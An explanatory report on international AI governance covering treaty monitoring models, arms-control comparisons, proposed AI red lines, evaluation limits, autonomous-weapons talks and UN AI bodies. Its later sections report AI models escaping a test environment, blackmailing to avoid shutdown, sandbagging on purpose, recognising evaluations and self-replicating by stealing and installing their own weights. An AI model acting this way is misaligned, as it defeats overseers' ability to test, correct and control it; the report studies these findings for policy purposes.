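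The right choice between a permanent body and a declaration depends partly on the type of problem. Thompson and Snidal's *International organization* reviews work that separates coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, such as assigning radio frequencies, everyone wants to settle on the same rule, and nobody gains by departing from it once it is set. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the rule while the other keeps it, so the agreement needs monitoring and enforcement.

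AI governance involves both coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. Agreeing on a common definition of a serious incident is mostly a coordination problem, and a committee or a declaration could settle it. Limiting how capable a model may become is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company or country that secretly ignores the limit may gain a lead. The case for an expensive permanent body rests mainly on agreements like capability limits.

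Permanent organisations can also disappear. Thompson and Snidal report that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992. They add that new organisations have generally followed deeper changes in world politics rather than caused them. This is a reason not to expect an AI body to create cooperation that governments do not want.

### How early detection can hold an agreement together

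A small model shows why monitoring matters in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have promised not to build a certain kind of dangerous model. In each period, a state receives one of these payoffs:

- *R* = 3 (the reward) if both keep the promise.
- *T* = 5 (the temptation) if it breaks the promise while the other keeps it.
- *P* = 1 (the punishment) if both break it.

A state that keeps the promise while the other cheats gets less than 1. If the states met only once, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. When they meet repeatedly, a cheater also has to consider what it will lose later. Let *d* be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one. With *d* = 0.8, a benefit next period is worth 80 percent of the same benefit now.

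Assume that each state keeps the promise until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then breaks it for good. If discovery takes *k* periods, a cheater collects 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards. The two totals are:

- Keeping the promise: *R*/(1 − *d*)
- Cheating: [*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P* *d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*)

Keeping the promise pays at least as well when *R* ≥ *T* − (*T* − *P*)*d*^*k*, which rearranges to

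*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At *d* = 0.8, an honest state's total is 3/0.2 = 15, and a cheater's total depends on how long it can hide its cheating.

| Periods before discovery (*k*) | *d*^*k* | Total from cheating | Total from keeping the promise | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.00 | 15 | Yes |
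| 2 | 0.64 | 12.20 | 15 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.512 | 14.76 | 15 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16.81 | 15 | No |

Monitoring works by shortening *k*, the time it takes to discover a violation. The states are equally selfish and the prizes are the same in the first and last rows. The agreement fails if a secret project comes to light through leaks after four periods, but it can survive if inspectors find the project after two. A declaration leaves discovery to intelligence services, journalists and whistleblowers, who may be quick or may take decades.

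The result depends on the other numbers. A more patient state, with *d* = 0.9, keeps its promise even if discovery takes six periods, while one with *d* = 0.7 cheats unless discovery takes only one. If the payoff from cheating is 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.75, and a state with *d* = 0.8 keeps its promise only if discovery takes one period. This would be the case in AI if a short secret lead were very valuable. If sanctions cut the cheater's payoff after discovery from 1 to −3, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the same state keeps its promise even if discovery takes six periods. Fast detection and heavy penalties can therefore partly replace each other.

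Even when the condition holds, the model shows only that cooperation is possible. If each state expects the other to cheat from the start, cheating is the sensible response, and both can keep cheating. The general result, which economists call the *folk theorem*, is that cooperation can be stable without a central authority when players meet repeatedly. Thompson and Snidal describe how political scientists used this result to answer realists, who held that states cannot cooperate without a world government.

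The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Most importantly, it assumes the game continues after the cheating is discovered. A state that used its secret lead to gain a lasting military or economic advantage might no longer care about retaliation, and then a short *k* would not deter it.

The model also assumes that every violation is detected and that there are no false alarms. In practice, a single false alarm could end the agreement permanently under the rule above. Verification therefore has to reassure states as well as deter violations, and Chayes (2006) called both functions critical even after the Cold War. Inspectors may protect an agreement as much by clearing a wrongly suspected state as by catching a violator.

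Breaches are also clear in the model, but real ones are often ambiguous. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that even the most intrusive inspections do little good if policymakers cannot decide whether an activity is allowed. Its example was a proposed treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, which would ban production only after a certain date. An inspector who found such material would have to show when the state had made it.

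Finally, the model has only two states, each acting as a single decision-maker. AI also involves companies, and several governments would have a stake. If one of ten members cheats, the other nine may not want to respond by abandoning the agreement, since that would hurt all of them. Realists add that states care more about their lead over rivals than about their own total gains, which makes cooperation harder, though Thompson and Snidal cite analyses that found this effect modest.

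### Biological and chemical weapons

Comparing the Biological Weapons Convention with the Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to testing the argument for a permanent body, because the treaties cover similar subjects but the first has no inspectors, while the second has the OPCW's full inspectorate.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
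| Permanent staff | Three, with a fourth post agreed in 2022 | Roughly 500 |
| Yearly cost around 2020 | About $1.4 million | About €70 million |
| Routine inspections | None | About 240 a year at industrial sites before the pandemic, plus checks on the destruction of weapons |
| Best-known violations | Soviet Union, Iraq | Syria; Britain and others also accuse Russia |

The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check that claim. In 1984, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme, but it could not prove the charge to everyone's satisfaction. Defectors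 supplied details from 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. In the terms of the model, *k* was close to two decades.

The agreement survived anyway, and the United States did not go back to making germ weapons. It had given them up in 1969, partly because its officials doubted they were useful. The Americans had little to gain by cheating, so they kept to the treaty without much help from monitoring.

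Under the chemical convention, inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. Germ weapons have no comparable inspections, so outsiders have had to take governments' word for what they destroyed. Inspectors also established facts quickly after some chemical attacks. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. In April 2017 an attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the OPCW confirmed within three months that the poison was sarin. That October, a joint OPCW-UN team blamed the Syrian government.

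Detection was fast in this case, but the response did not follow the model. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint team's mandate, and Syria used chemical weapons again. An inspectorate also depends on member states trusting its findings, and according to Inkstick's *Arms Control in Today's Disinformation Environment*, Russia's conduct over Syria has already reduced that trust.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has had more known violations in recent years than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. This is weak evidence about whether inspectors help, because inspectors find violations and a treaty without them will look cleaner than it is. The absence of known biological weapons programmes since the 1990s may mean that none exist or that nobody has looked. Syria's chemical attacks also left victims, whereas a laboratory that breeds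 pathogens leaves nothing in public view. The quick finding at Khan Shaykhun therefore does not show that the OPCW would find a hidden stockpile as fast.

Chemical weapons are also easier to track than biological ones, because armies need them by the tonne, and large plants and purchases of raw materials are fairly easy to spot. A biological weapon can be grown from a tiny sample with equipment that vaccine makers also use. Negotiators included inspections in the chemical treaty partly because they were more practical there. From 1995 to 2001 governments tried to add verification to the biological convention, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2026 *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* judged that existing law already provides a basis for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but that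 a consensus on expanded obligations is unlikely in practice.

The weapons also differed in military value, and governments wrote one treaty during the Cold War and the other after it. The comparison does support the narrower claim that the chemical inspectorate established facts no government could have established alone, including a count of destroyed weapons that both Russia and the United States accepted. However, the inspectorate could not make Syria's allies act on its findings.

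### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Two cases cannot settle the matter, so a review covering many treaties is useful. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that measured the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Its plan, published in advance as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by policy field and by type of enforcement. This makes it less likely that the team went looking for a striking result afterwards.

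The studies measured very different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour. To combine them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. They then compared six fields:

| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters, security | No measurable effect overall |

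Some treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a commercial treaty, was associated with less child labour.

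The result most relevant to a standing AI body is that, of the four mechanisms the team tested outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* describes enforcement as the prospect of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no association. Taken at face value, this suggests that an office which only collects reports is unlikely to change behaviour.

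The repeated game gives a reason to expect this result, because discovering a violation early deters nobody if there are no consequences. But "oversight" in many treaties falls well short of inspection. Human rights treaties often rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints, while disarmament treaties rely more on independent inspectors, according to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*. The null result for oversight therefore provides little evidence about the effect of inspectors with a right of entry.

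The same article offers an explanation for why trade treaties work. Members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each benefits directly when the others comply, and can bring a claim when they don't. A state gains no comparable advantage when a distant government treats its prisoners better. An AI agreement would resemble trade if members offered each other something valuable, such as access to markets or technology, and withdrew it from members who cheated.

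The study has limits that are easy to miss from its title. A finding of no measurable effect can reflect weak data, and Poirier and Hoffman describe many treaties outside trade as insufficiently studied. Trade researchers have decades of records for thousands of pairs of countries. Because a Z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, better records may explain some of the gap between trade and the other fields.

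The enforcement result is also an association, and states decide which treaties get enforcement. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, expect the United States to support enforcement when it would change other countries' behaviour considerably and American behaviour very little. So treaties with penalties may be ones that powerful states already wanted to work. Adding penalties to an AI treaty that Washington and Beijing disliked might just keep them out of it.

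Two more findings complicate the case for a permanent body. Smaller negotiating forums did better, and Nautilus quotes Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the study, suggesting groups of fewer than about five countries. Groups that small would fit frontier AI reasonably well, since so few countries build the leading models, but they would leave out most of the people the models affect. The treaties' effects were also largest when measured from signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

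Hoffman's team takes this as a sign that treaties work more through the pressure and persuasion of negotiation than through law. If so, the result partly favours declarations, which also have a signing ceremony. Another explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing course, so the treaty records the change rather than causing it.

### Whether states break rules because they won't or because they can't

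The emphasis on enforcement contradicts an older school of thought. In the 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, author of the 2006 article on verification, argued that states comply with most treaties most of the time. In Thompson and Snidal's summary of this "managerial school", violations usually come from unclear wording, mistakes or a lack of capacity, and seldom from deliberate cheating. On this view, sanctions are expensive and mostly fail to address the causes of violations, so a permanent body should explain the rules, settle disputes about their meaning and help governments that lack money or skilled staff.

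A government that has nobody able to test a frontier AI model cannot know whether a company in its territory is following an international rule, even if it signed in good faith. Many states would be in this position if a treaty took effect tomorrow, and lending them engineers would achieve more than threatening them with penalties.

In a 1996 reply, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were sceptical of good compliance records. They measured an agreement's *depth* by how far it moved states from what they would have done without it. States comply with shallow agreements even without enforcement, so a researcher who studies mostly those will wrongly conclude that enforcement is unnecessary.

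The repeated game illustrates their reply. Suppose the two states agree to a stricter limit, which raises the reward for mutual restraint from 3 to 4 and the temptation to cheat from 5 to 8, because a cheat gains more over a rival that holds back. The threshold becomes (8 − 4)/(8 − 1), or about 0.57. At *d* = 0.8 the agreement survives a delay of only two periods, compared with three for the shallower one. Deeper agreements offer more but need faster detection or heavier penalties.

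Evidence from climate policy seems to fit the argument of Downs and his colleagues. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires countries to report publicly on their progress but imposes no sanctions. Research described in UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act on climate* suggests that such publicity works best on countries that are already strongly committed, and least on those that most need a push.

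Both kinds of breach occur under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Dozens of members have been slow to pass the national laws it requires, and OPCW staff help them draft these laws and train their chemists. But Syria's government ordered its chemical attacks, so training would not have stopped them.

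## Which red lines have been proposed, and how to make one testable

Scientists, campaigners, officials and company leaders have proposed many red lines for AI since 2024, but most are one sentence long, and an inspector could not yet apply them. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention know what to look for because the treaty lists chemicals and the amounts that a factory has to declare.

The best-known attempt is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' own plan asks only for a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement opening them, by that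 date. The organisers had also hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse a first set of lines, but governments there settled on seven general principles. The European Union's AI Act bans some practices in its own market, but with less than four weeks of 2026 left, no wider agreement contains the kind of list the signatories want.

### Four kinds of red line

The organisers sort their examples into AI uses and AI behaviours, and describe behaviours as what the systems can do. This puts a model that attacks a power grid in the same category as one that is only capable of attacking it. An inspector would need different evidence for each, so it helps to split the proposals further.

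| Kind | What it forbids | Example | When an outsider could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | People doing something with AI | Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Usually after the act, if at all |
| Behaviour | A model acting in a certain way | Escaping from a test environment | During a test or after an incident |
| Capability | Building or releasing a model that is able to do something | Giving real help with a biological weapon | After training, ideally before release |
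| Development | Building a type of system, or using a method to build it | Superintelligence | Before or during training |

Lines lower in the table can prevent harm earlier, but they also stop more harmless work and depend more on predictions about what a system would do.

Most existing law restricts how AI is used, and some red lines on use already exist on paper. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that only humans would hold nuclear launch authority, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Global Call would add bans on systems that pretend to be human and on manipulating large populations. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting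 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei's line probably has the best chance of wide support, partly because it would change the law little. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method, though it doesn't provide for inspections. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel 2025, Carnegie Endowment). A new agreement would therefore matter mainly for the duties it gave AI developers, such as testing their models.

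A red line can also have wide support but little effect. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Five years later, in the speech *HRC63*, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk (2026), named three UNESCO members, Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, among the countries where digital surveillance is becoming a stronger tool of repression.

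Chinese and Western scientists proposed a different sort of list in Beijing in March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
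- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood of crossing the other lines, or its ability to do so.

Only the line on power is strictly about behaviour. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from being able to do these things, so a model could cross them without misbehaving. The scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research group FAR.AI.

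In his September 2026 speech, Türk asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines. He gave no list, but he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. OpenAI had already confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Fifteen American state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve the evidence, but no international rule determined what should happen next.

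The proposals that go furthest would limit AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Türk's letter to governments and companies on 14 September 2026 was narrower. He wanted companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. Two days earlier, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. A slowdown can be large or small, so it would need a numerical limit to work as a red line.

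### The lines that recur

| Subject | Global Call | Beijing statement | Türk, September 2026 | Amodei at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | | Biological weapons |
| Damaging cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | | |
| Self-copying or self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Limits until it is safe | |
| Escaping human control in other ways | Developers must be able to shut a system down | Power seeking, deception | Escape, blackmail | Common tests, no ban |
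| Weapons that kill without human control | Yes | | Yes | |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | | | |

Loss of human control appears in every column, and weapons of mass destruction in three. The organisers of the Global Call write that the same six subjects came up independently at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers all six and adds critical infrastructure and human rights. The same organisations convened the discussions, which weakens this overlap as evidence.

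The agreement between Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing carries more weight, and Chinese official documents have moved in a similar direction. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote in September 2026 that AI might develop beyond human anticipation and control, and listed disobedience and deception among the risks of models. MIRI, a Californian research institute, wants an international halt to development of the most advanced AI, so it has a reason to emphasise such signals.

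### What a line needs before anyone can enforce it

Nuclear safeguards are a good example of a finished line. The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons would by itself tell an inspector very little. The IAEA and its members made it workable by adding five things:

- **A definition.** States may not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.
- **A measurement.** Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the operator's records.
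- **A trigger value.** The IAEA plans its checks around a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms. Above roughly that amount, it cannot exclude that a state could make a bomb.
- **A responsible party.** Each state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and answers for its companies.
- **An agreed consequence.** The IAEA's board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

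Setting the eight-kilogram plutonium threshold required judgement at each step, and critics have argued for decades that a skilled bomb designer needs much less. But the weight of plutonium doesn't depend on who measures it, so an American and a Russian inspector who disagree about the threshold can still agree on how much plutonium a container holds.

Most proposed AI red lines lack several of the five features. The agreement on nuclear launch authority has a clear definition and two clearly responsible governments, but neither can inspect the other's command system. A ban on superintelligence would need a settled definition of the term, which does not yet exist, and Trump's order that federal agencies use the term for AI in general has made its meaning even less clear.

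A plan that Amodei published in June 2026 has more of the parts of a testable red line. Models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to Public TV. Compute is fairly easy to count, so it works well for deciding which models must be tested, but somebody would still have to decide what result counts as failing.

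### Turning "no self-replication" into a rule

The Global Call and the Beijing statement both include a ban on autonomous self-replication. Researchers have already tried to test for self-replication, and two of the teams reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two freely downloadable models the tools to operate a computer and told them to make a running copy of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen succeeded in nine of ten attempts, and Meta's Llama in five. In April 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. They concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

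The teams measured different things. The Fudan models had access to their own weights and only had to start a second copy. The British tests covered the skills a model would need to spread by itself, including obtaining money and computers, stealing its own weights, installing them elsewhere and staying running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long.

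A workable rule has to choose between these meanings. The one below is an illustration, and other choices would be reasonable.

| Requirement | What the slogan leaves open | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as copying itself? | The model obtains computers that its developer does not control, installs a working copy of itself and keeps it running, without a human approving that act |
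| Measurement | How would anyone find out? | An outside laboratory makes the model attempt the whole sequence 100 times in a closed network with simulated banks and cloud companies |
| Trigger value | How much success is too much? | One complete success |
| Responsible party | Who has to answer? | The developer answers to its national regulator, and the state to other states |
| Consequence | What happens then? | No release, and no unsupervised internet access inside the company, until the model passes a new test |

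The definition excludes ordinary copying, such as when a company's software starts and stops many copies of its model to serve customers. Approval is harder to define. If an engineer tells a model to "do whatever is needed" to keep a service running and the model rents outside computers, whether the engineer approved the rental is a legal question that a better test would not answer. The definition also leaves out self-improvement, which the Beijing scientists put in the same red line and which would need its own rule.

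The trigger value has to account for how many attempts a model gets. Suppose the sequence has four stages and a model succeeds at each half the time. If the stages are independent, it completes all four in 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, of its attempts. The chance of at least one complete success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)^*n*, which is 48 percent for ten attempts and 96 percent for fifty. A rule that allowed ten attempts and was triggered by one complete success would therefore stop this model about half the time, by chance.

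More attempts help, but a test with no successes never proves that the model lacks the ability. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts still has a 37 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row. That risk may be acceptable for a model in a closed laboratory. After release, users might run the same model millions of times, and a 1 percent success rate would then mean tens of thousands of successes. Officials would have to decide how much risk to accept, as they do for aircraft and medicines.

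Responsibility is easiest to assign when one company trains a model and keeps it on its own servers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can add tools or train the model further, so a model that passed the test may later fail it. The rule could require the original developer to test for foreseeable changes, or make whoever modifies a model responsible for the result. The first option discourages open release, and the second is hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous users.

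The Global Call would prohibit developing as well as deploying a system that can replicate itself, but this test can only be run on a model that already exists. A developer whose model fails has therefore already broken the ban on development, possibly without intending to, so developers have a reason not to test. A duty to stop, secure the weights and report would encourage more honest testing than a penalty for having trained the model.

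### Why test results make a weak legal trigger

Testing a trained model is less direct than weighing plutonium, because testers see only what the model does in the situations they set up. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to several ways this can mislead them.

Some models can tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13 percent of the conversations in one set of safety tests. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the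 model misbehaved more in some tests. In February 2026 the second *International AI Safety Report* concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

This matters most for lines on behaviour, because a model may behave well only while it believes it is being watched. Lines on capability have a different weakness, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test. In late 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research let models find a document stating that high scores on an arithmetic test would lead the developer to remove the skill. Several models then gave wrong answers on purpose. The setting was artificial, but a treaty would publish its trigger values, and future models would probably read them during training.

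Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found that eight hours on a single advanced chip were enough to improve an AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent. A laboratory that skipped this step would have underestimated what a moderately determined criminal could get from the same model. A treaty could set the amount of effort in advance, which would make results comparable between countries. But the procedure would need regular updates as people found better ways to use models.

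For these reasons a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that completes the forbidden task has the ability, but a model may fail because the testers were unlucky, unskilled or deceived. The scientists in Beijing therefore put the burden on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line, and mentioned rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do it. Nobody has produced such guarantees or proofs for a frontier model, so in practice developers would have to rely on tests.

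Companies have in effect tried a mild version of this burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions when it released ChatGPT Agent, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of the danger. A red line would have demanded more than safeguards, and a company that expects to lose a product will interpret an uncertain result less cautiously than one that only has to add them.

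Many dangerous capabilities also serve legitimate work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN that after OpenAI's agents breached the company, it defended itself with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is one case, and Hugging Face promotes open models. But defenders need to find software flaws before attackers do, and a rule against AI that can find them would deny that ability to both.

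The Global Call tries to get around this by describing harmful circumstances. One of its proposed lines would cover AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can patch them. Whether a model crosses that line depends on how quickly companies around the world install updates, which no developer controls, so the same model could be legal one year and illegal the next. A line on use avoids this problem because it punishes attacks rather than the capability to carry them out. But it only takes effect after an attack, which is too late for an engineered pandemic.

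### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent longer on weapons that kill without human control than on any other AI red line. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, in an interview with Goldberg, traced the discussion to a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, an independent expert on unlawful killings. Heyns asked states to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. The talks then moved to Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

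The CCW seemed a good choice, because its members had already banned a weapon before any army used it widely. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such a laser has a recognisable purpose, but autonomy is harder to see. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention once somebody has switched them on. Many drones are not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and public information often does not establish how much a human was involved in a particular attack. Of the five requirements, measurement is probably the hardest to meet here.

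Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts followed in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for them. Campaigners wanted a treaty, but the United States, Russia and others resisted, partly by arguing that existing law was enough. American officials also argued that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

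Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so any one of its 128 members can stop a proposal. This shaped the mandate the members gave the experts in 2023, which was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the instrument would be binding, so opponents of a treaty could take part. The experts reached consensus on the elements before the review conference of November 2026, but the conference still had to address the most contested question, whether the instrument would be binding.

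By then the weapons had apparently reached the battlefield. In September, Türk referred to reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and that Ukraine had field-tested similar weapons. António Guterres had asked a year earlier for a binding ban by the end of 2026, according to Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest, and accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

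The conference ran from 16 to 20 November and ended after four o'clock the next morning. Some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections on procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them.

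The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that the mandate sets no clear path to a binding agreement after 13 years of talks, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

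The result is progress, since members have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument. But decisions will also require consensus when the experts report in 2028, so the countries that refused a binding commitment in November can refuse it again. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members follow existing rules.

Votes at the UN General Assembly show how much difference the decision rule makes. In October 2026, 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A majority is enough there, but the resolutions do not bind anyone. The gap between 163 and about 100 probably reflects the wording, because a state can support negotiations without committing to a binding result.

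Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW, as some have done before. When the CCW produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which led to a treaty in 2008. Both treaties came quickly because reluctant states could not block them, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Support for such treaties can also fade when members feel more threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave the landmine treaty.

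## The international AI bodies that exist and what they may do

Some governments may now take the talks on autonomous weapons out of Geneva. Since 2024, governments have set up several forums for AI in general: a UN scientific panel, a yearly UN conference, a network of testing institutes, an organisation in Shanghai and a dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Their founding texts set out what they may do, and most grant powers to study, advise and convene.

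### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to closer cooperation on AI. The General Assembly followed it in August 2025 by creating two bodies, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. Because a General Assembly resolution created both bodies, no state had to ratify anything and they could start work within a year, but they cannot bind anyone. The resolution also limits them to civilian AI.

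The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes names after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The weapons talks require consensus, so the American vote would have blocked the panel there.

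American opposition still matters because the panel reviews existing research and cannot demand data from companies or governments. American companies hold much of the newest evidence about frontier models and can decide what to share.

The AI panel's mandate is to publish one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and shorter thematic briefs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does similar work, but governments approve the summary of each of its reports line by line. Although that takes years and a long final session, a government that has approved every sentence finds it hard to dispute the findings later. The AI panel writes its own text, which is faster and makes the text easier for governments to ignore.

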